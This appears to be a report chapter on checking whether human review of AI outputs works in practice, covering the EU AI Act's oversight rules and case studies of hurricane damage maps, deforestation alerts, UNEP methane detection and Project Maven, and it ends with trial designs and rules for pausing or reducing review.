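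However, the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. It also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. Regulators could also demand evidence that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test how effective overseers are. An experiment would meet part of Green's demand, but a checklist could confirm the fear, since the council could tick "officer can override the map" without knowing whether any officer ever would. Public review has limits too, because people at a council meeting are no more likely than the officer to notice that a flood map is the wrong edition.

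Green's argument seems strongest for uses that are exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission's draft exempts a flood tool partly because analysts and a commander will confirm its assessment. Human review then replaces the other safeguards, although nobody has to show that the commander would catch an error.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that after an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators received much of the blame. A light on their control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The council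 officer is in a similar position, with a finished map on the screen and no sign of which edition it is based on.

The usual reply is that somebody has to answer for the result. Otherwise, people who are harmed face what the philosopher Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Elish objects to blame that exceeds a person's control, so the council can address both concerns by matching each person's responsibility to their power to prevent the error. Article 26 supports this approach by requiring training, authority and support for overseers, but it probably won't protect this officer, because the flood notices are not high-risk. The council could adopt the same conditions voluntarily. If the screen then warned of a newer edition and a trained officer with time to check sent the notices anyway, it would be fair to blame the officer.

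## Checking in operation whether the review works

An office that makes someone responsible for reviewing an AI system's output can find out whether that person catches errors only by keeping records once the system is running. Several organisations have published accounts of AI systems that people review in daily use. Most include how much the system processed, but few include how many errors the reviewers caught or missed.

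### What to record

Suppose a GIS agent produces 1,000 outputs in a month, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers reject 20. At least 30 wrong outputs passed, even if every rejection was right. The office sees only the 20 rejections, which could arise in very different ways:

| Wrong outputs | Rejected correctly | Rejected by mistake | Wrong outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
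| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

To tell these cases apart, the office also needs to know the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 40 errors during the month and reviewers catch 16, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate and all 20 rejections were right, there were about 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50 real errors, and reviewers missed 30. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 25% to 55%, so reviewers may have missed between 16 and 60 real errors.

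The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the office would conclude that 5 errors had passed, which is too few. The office should also have a second person judge a sample of the rejected outputs, mixed with accepted ones, to find out how many rejections were mistakes.

Time per item can show when a review has become a formality, since nobody can check the CRS, the distance and the date of every layer in two seconds. The office should look at the fastest reviews rather than the average, because one case that takes 100 minutes and fifty that take two seconds each average about two minutes. A slow review is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the screen open over lunch.

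Complaints, field visits and corrections by other offices reveal errors after the output has been issued. The office should trace each error to the record of the run, which shows who reviewed the output, what they saw and how long they took. It should count these errors by the month in which it issued the output. Otherwise, a mistake made in May that a resident reports in September will look like a problem with September's reviewers. Reports can also increase because people have started to look harder.

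### Damage maps after two hurricanes

In 2024, researchers at Texas A&M University used an image-interpretation model to rate building damage in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes it as the first such system for drone images to operate in federally declared disasters. Software stitched the images into a map, and the model gave each building outline a damage label. Members of the research team, working remotely, inspected all the model's output by hand before emergency managers received it.

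The model rated 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, but Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet captured meaningful measures of the system's impact. The model reached a macro-F1 score of 0.55 on four disasters that they had kept out of the training data, compared with 0.18 for random guessing, so the inspectors probably had many wrong labels to find.

A second account, *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), is explicitly not a study of accuracy, but it records one clear case in which review caught a problem. The images of Dekle Beach arrived at reduced resolution because the connection from the field was too weak to send the originals quickly. Each pixel covered about 25 cm of ground, compared with less than 2 cm on another map from the same hurricane. The researchers judged the model's labels for Dekle Beach invalid and withheld them.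 When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label.

The inspection therefore stopped a map that was too coarse to rely on. An expert can see that problem at once, but a single wrong label on a sharp image is much harder to notice. We can therefore infer little from this catch about how many individual errors got through on the other maps.

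The building outlines at Dekle Beach also did not line up with the images, so the model was partly rating lawns and driveways. The researchers corrected 46 outlines by hand. With the full-resolution images, the corrections changed 39.1% of the labels. An office could record the resolution and alignment of every map and use software to hold back any that fall outside tested limits. Reviewers would then have more time to check individual buildings.

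The 18 minutes also made up very little of the total time. In every case, the researchers could run the model only about a day after news that a crew had collected images. During Debby, the one GIS specialist available at an emergency operations centre soon had too much to do, and other staff struggled with the map files, so the team added tables with street addresses. To find out whether AI speeds up its decisions, an agency should measure the time from the flight to the decision.

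Users may not ask for evidence that the review works. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies and received only one question about how they had evaluated the model. The practitioners cared more about whether the output fitted their existing work.

A related model labelled roads as damaged or clear after the same two hurricanes. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), practitioners inspected reported damage immediately but largely ignored the labels for clear roads. A fallen tree on a road marked "clear" could therefore go unnoticed until someone tried to drive there. A log of errors found later would consist mostly of false alarms, like the complaints about the council's flood notices.

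### Deforestation alerts in Brazil

MapBiomas, a Brazilian network that maps land use, gathers deforestation alerts from several monitoring systems and checks them before publication. Software first removes alerts that overlap with earlier ones or with land already mapped as farmland or replanted forest. Analysts then compare satellite images from before and after the suspected clearing. MapBiomas says they discard false alarms and record the reason, such as plantation forestry, farming or seasonal change. A technician who refines the outline of the clearing can also reject the alert. Finally, MapBiomas says, a supervisor for each biome, such as the Amazon or the Cerrado savanna, audits every refined alert.

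This describes a procedure and does not measure how well it works. Recording the reasons for rejections is still worth copying, because the reasons can show where a problem starts, while a count alone would show only that something had changed. For example, if rejections for seasonal change doubled in one dry month, the office could look for a source that misclassifies bare trees as cleared land.

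The three human checks protect mainly against false alarms. The supervisor audits alerts that analysts have accepted, so the audit misses real clearings that an analyst wrongly rejects or that the software removes because an old map wrongly shows the land as a farm. Checking a monthly sample of rejected and removed alerts would show how often this happens.

Finding forest clearings that a warning system missed takes a separate search. The Japanese agencies JICA and JAXA have run JJ-FAST, a radar-based warning system for tropical forests, since 2016. In a large validation exercise, experts searched daily satellite images of three areas in Brazil, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. *ALOS-2 Robust Operational Deforestation Detection and Early Warning in Amazonia* reports that this allowed the first reliable measurement of both how many alerts were right and how many clearings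 the system missed. The version tested dates from November 2024, about eight years after the system began issuing warnings.

### Methane plumes

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes far more detailed counts. Its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) looks for large methane leaks in satellite images and notifies governments and companies, which can then repair them. One of its AI models works on images from three instruments that record hundreds of narrow bands of light. Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025), in *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, give the results of eleven months of use:

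| Instrument | AI plumes confirmed by analysts | AI plumes rejected by analysts | Plumes only analysts found | AI plumes awaiting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 12,469 | 707 | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 14,066 | 248 | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 2,203 | 121 | 12,371 |
| Total | 2,851 | 28,738 | 1,076 | 112,778 |

Analysts see each proposed plume alongside the wind, known oil and gas sites, and images of the same place from other dates, which help them recognize rocks or buildings that resemble methane. They rejected 91% of the plumes they reviewed. Without this review, MARS would have had about ten false alarms for every real leak. The confirmed plumes led to 834 notifications.

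An analyst marks the real plumes in a scene and then deletes all the AI's other detections with one click. This saves a great deal of time, but any real plume the analyst overlooks is recorded as a false alarm by the AI. To measure how often this happens, UNEP could have a second analyst check a random sample of a few hundred deleted detections.

The AI found 73% of the plumes that analysts knew about: 79% of those from oil and gas, but only 63% of those from coal. Růžička and colleagues point out that coal plumes often occur in mountains, where they have different shapes, and that the training data contained few of them. UNEP was also surveying coal mines systematically during those months, and when people search harder, they find more of the plumes the AI missed, which lowers its measured detection rate.

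None of these figures includes plumes that both the AI and the analysts missed. An office can estimate how many there are if some analysts search a random set of scenes without seeing the AI's output. Suppose the AI finds 100 real plumes in those scenes, the analysts find 80, and 60 are on both lists. The AI has then found 60 of the analysts' 80 plumes, or 75%. If it found 75% of all plumes in the scenes, the total would be about 133. The two lists together contain 120, so about 13 are missing from both. This estimate is probably too low, because faint plumes are hard for both to find.

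The last column of the table shows another warning sign, which is that analysts had yet to review 78% of the plumes the AI had proposed. If 9% of these were real, the same share as among the reviewed plumes, the backlog would contain about 10,000 real plumes. The true number is probably much lower, because analysts can confirm an obvious plume without reviewing the rest of the scene. Still, leaks can continue while their plumes await review, and reviewers may start to hurry as the queue grows.

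A second UNEP model covers more than 3,800 known or suspected leak sites, using images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites. Analysts again review every detection before UNEP notifies anyone, and a third analyst confirms each plume that will lead to a notification. Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*, tested the model on all the images from 2024, and their results show why a rejection share can change when nothing is wrong:

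| | Sites in the training data | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain a plume | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Plumes the model flagged | 79% | 78% |
| Plume-free images the model flagged | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Flagged images that contain a plume | 41% | 13% |

The model performed almost equally well at new and familiar sites. But plumes were rarer at the new sites, so a reviewer who judged every flagged image correctly would have rejected 87% of them there, compared with 59% at the familiar sites. An office that adds new sites should therefore separately track the share of flagged images that reviewers reject there.

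Most of the other published results for MARS concern volume. The second model led to 2,776 notifications in 26 months. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues calculate that analysts who start with the model's most likely detections need to look at about 22 times fewer images to find 500 plumes, so a team of five can do work that would otherwise take dozens of people. For the whole system, UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that analysts process 12 to 15 times more data with AI, and that AI-assisted work found 80% to 85% of the confirmed detections before expert review. Slides hosted by the satellite committee CEOS (2026) put the total at nearly 300,000 images in 2025. These figures are strong evidence that AI saves labour, but they don't measure how often the analysts are right.

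Replies to leak notifications can help check whether the review works. In Kazakhstan, an operator inspected a site after a notification, found a faulty valve and replaced it, and later satellite images showed that the leak had stopped. Guidance by the International Energy Agency (IEA) proposes that governments verify each operator's reply and document the event. If UNEP linked these documents to its review records, it could count confirmed leaks and false alarms for each analyst. However, the IEA describes the response rate as relatively low, and Bloomberg Philanthropies' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks* reports that only ten countries had reached 80%. Operators may also have reasons to deny a leak.

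Methane is unusually well suited to planted tests. In experiments led by Stanford University, a team released known amounts of gas while satellites passed overhead. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran their model on the images. It detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour and raised no false alarms, but found only 5 of 13 releases between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. UNEP could mix the same images into analysts' normal work and check their answers against the known releases, without relying on another expert.

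### Military image analysis

In military image analysis, an error can kill people within minutes, and outsiders can rarely examine the records. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses AI to detect objects such as vehicles in images and video from drones and other sources. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes Maven's part in a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha.

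US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat survived but lost his right arm. He told the broadcaster NPR that his friends were driving him home, after what Shabibi describes as a day's work at an olive press.

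The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. The AI's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The AI correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the commander had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. An agency that recorded only correct and false detections would count this one as a success. It would also need to record who judged the people to be a threat, on what evidence, and how long the judgment took.

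In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that AI makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. The article compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths after, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

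Much of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Looser rules for strikes may explain even that rise, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to gather enough cases to establish AI's role. The figures therefore neither show that Maven caused deaths nor support the claim that it prevented them.

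The dispute has grown as the military relies more on such systems. An official said Maven's software has replaced "six, eight, ten" others (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them (Democracy Now!, 2026, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*). This fits the laboratory results on automation bias, but how often it happens in military units is unknown. After a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts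 shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The developer's opinion about the risk does not establish what AI did in the strike.

In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the agency had begun to issue some intelligence products that no human had worked on. These products have no reviewer, so there is no rejection share or time per item to measure, and only an audit after release can show how many are wrong. The agency would need to keep their error rate separate from that of reviewed products. It could not attribute the difference to review, because it would presumably automate the easier products first.

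### What records cannot show without a comparison

For every system described here, the records cover only what happened with AI and review together, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. UNEP issues more notifications than it used to, but it has also added satellites and sites. Florida's emergency managers received damage labels after Helene, but nobody mapped a similar town without AI to see whether help arrived later there.

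To learn whether review helps, the office has to compare the AI's output before and after review, which is fairly easy if the software saves both versions. Learning whether AI helps requires comparing analysts who use it with analysts who don't, given the same images and the same number of hours. UNEP's counts are good evidence on whether review helps, at least for false alarms, but not on whether AI does.

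### A trial that an agency could run

An agency such as UNEP could answer both questions with a single set of images. It would choose sites at random, take their next images and handle each image in three ways:

1. The software saves the AI's output before anyone reviews it.
2. One group of analysts reviews that output in the usual way.
3. Another group searches the same images without AI, in the same total time.

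The agency would randomly assign analysts to the groups and swap the groups halfway through, so that one group's greater skill doesn't decide the result. Specialists who have seen none of the answers would then create the reference labels, using later images and reports from operators. The agency would compare the plumes missed, the false alarms and the hours worked. Any real leak found during the trial would still lead to the usual notification.

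About 290 real plumes would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed plumes from 30% to 20%, even if each method had its own images. Testing all three methods on the same images usually requires fewer plumes. In the 2024 test, one image in 24 contained a plume, so the agency would need roughly 7,000 images. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues put the time for labelling an image by hand at up to five minutes, so one specialist would need at most about 580 hours to produce the reference labels. The images should come from many sites.

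For damage maps, the agency could use past disasters for which it has ground inspections and which were not in the model's training data. The armed forces could use archived footage for which investigators later established who was in each vehicle. They should score analysts on recognizing civilians as well as on finding the vehicle. Such footage may be scarce. Analysts would also probably do better in these tests than in a live raid, where they are under more pressure.

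A trial's results also go out of date, because a new model can make different mistakes and reviewers who have worked with AI for two years may behave differently from those who started last month. Saving the AI's output before review takes little effort, so the agency can continue that part of the comparison permanently on a small random sample.

### When to pause, add review or reduce it

The office should decide in advance which results will lead to action, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. It also has to allow for chance. If reviewers normally catch 60% of 40 planted errors, they will catch 24 in an average month. A month in which they catch 21 could easily be chance, but they would catch 17 or fewer by chance only about once in fifty months.

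| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Images with a resolution, sensor or region that nobody has tested | Pause release until experts have checked a sample |
| An error that led to harm, or nearly did, in a use that nobody can undo | Pause that use and trace the run |
| A clear fall in the share of planted errors caught | Add a second reviewer and look for the cause |
| A backlog that grows for several weeks | Add reviewers or take in fewer images |
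| Fewer rejections, while audits find as many errors in the AI's output as before | Add review, because more errors are probably passing |
| As many errors after review as before it | Replace the check with a different one |
| Hardly any errors in a large audit of the AI's output before review | Reduce review where mistakes do little harm |

When an office pauses, it stops releasing results, so it needs a fallback. After a hurricane, for example, emergency managers can still look at the drone images themselves, as they did before the AI existed. An office without a fallback will be tempted to release a doubtful map because it has nothing else to offer.

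Before adding a second reviewer, the office should find out which kinds of error reviewers miss. If they catch false flags but overlook damage that the AI missed, they need time to search the images the AI did not flag.

Less review is reasonable when the evidence is strong and the stakes are low. Suppose experts audit 600 randomly chosen drain labels before review and find no errors. The true error rate is then probably below 0.5%, and the office could have people review one label in ten and accept the rest without review. It should keep auditing a random sample of the unreviewed labels and return to full review whenever the model, the sensor or the region changes. The same result would not justify dropping the review of an evacuation map, where one wrong label in 200 could leave a family behind.
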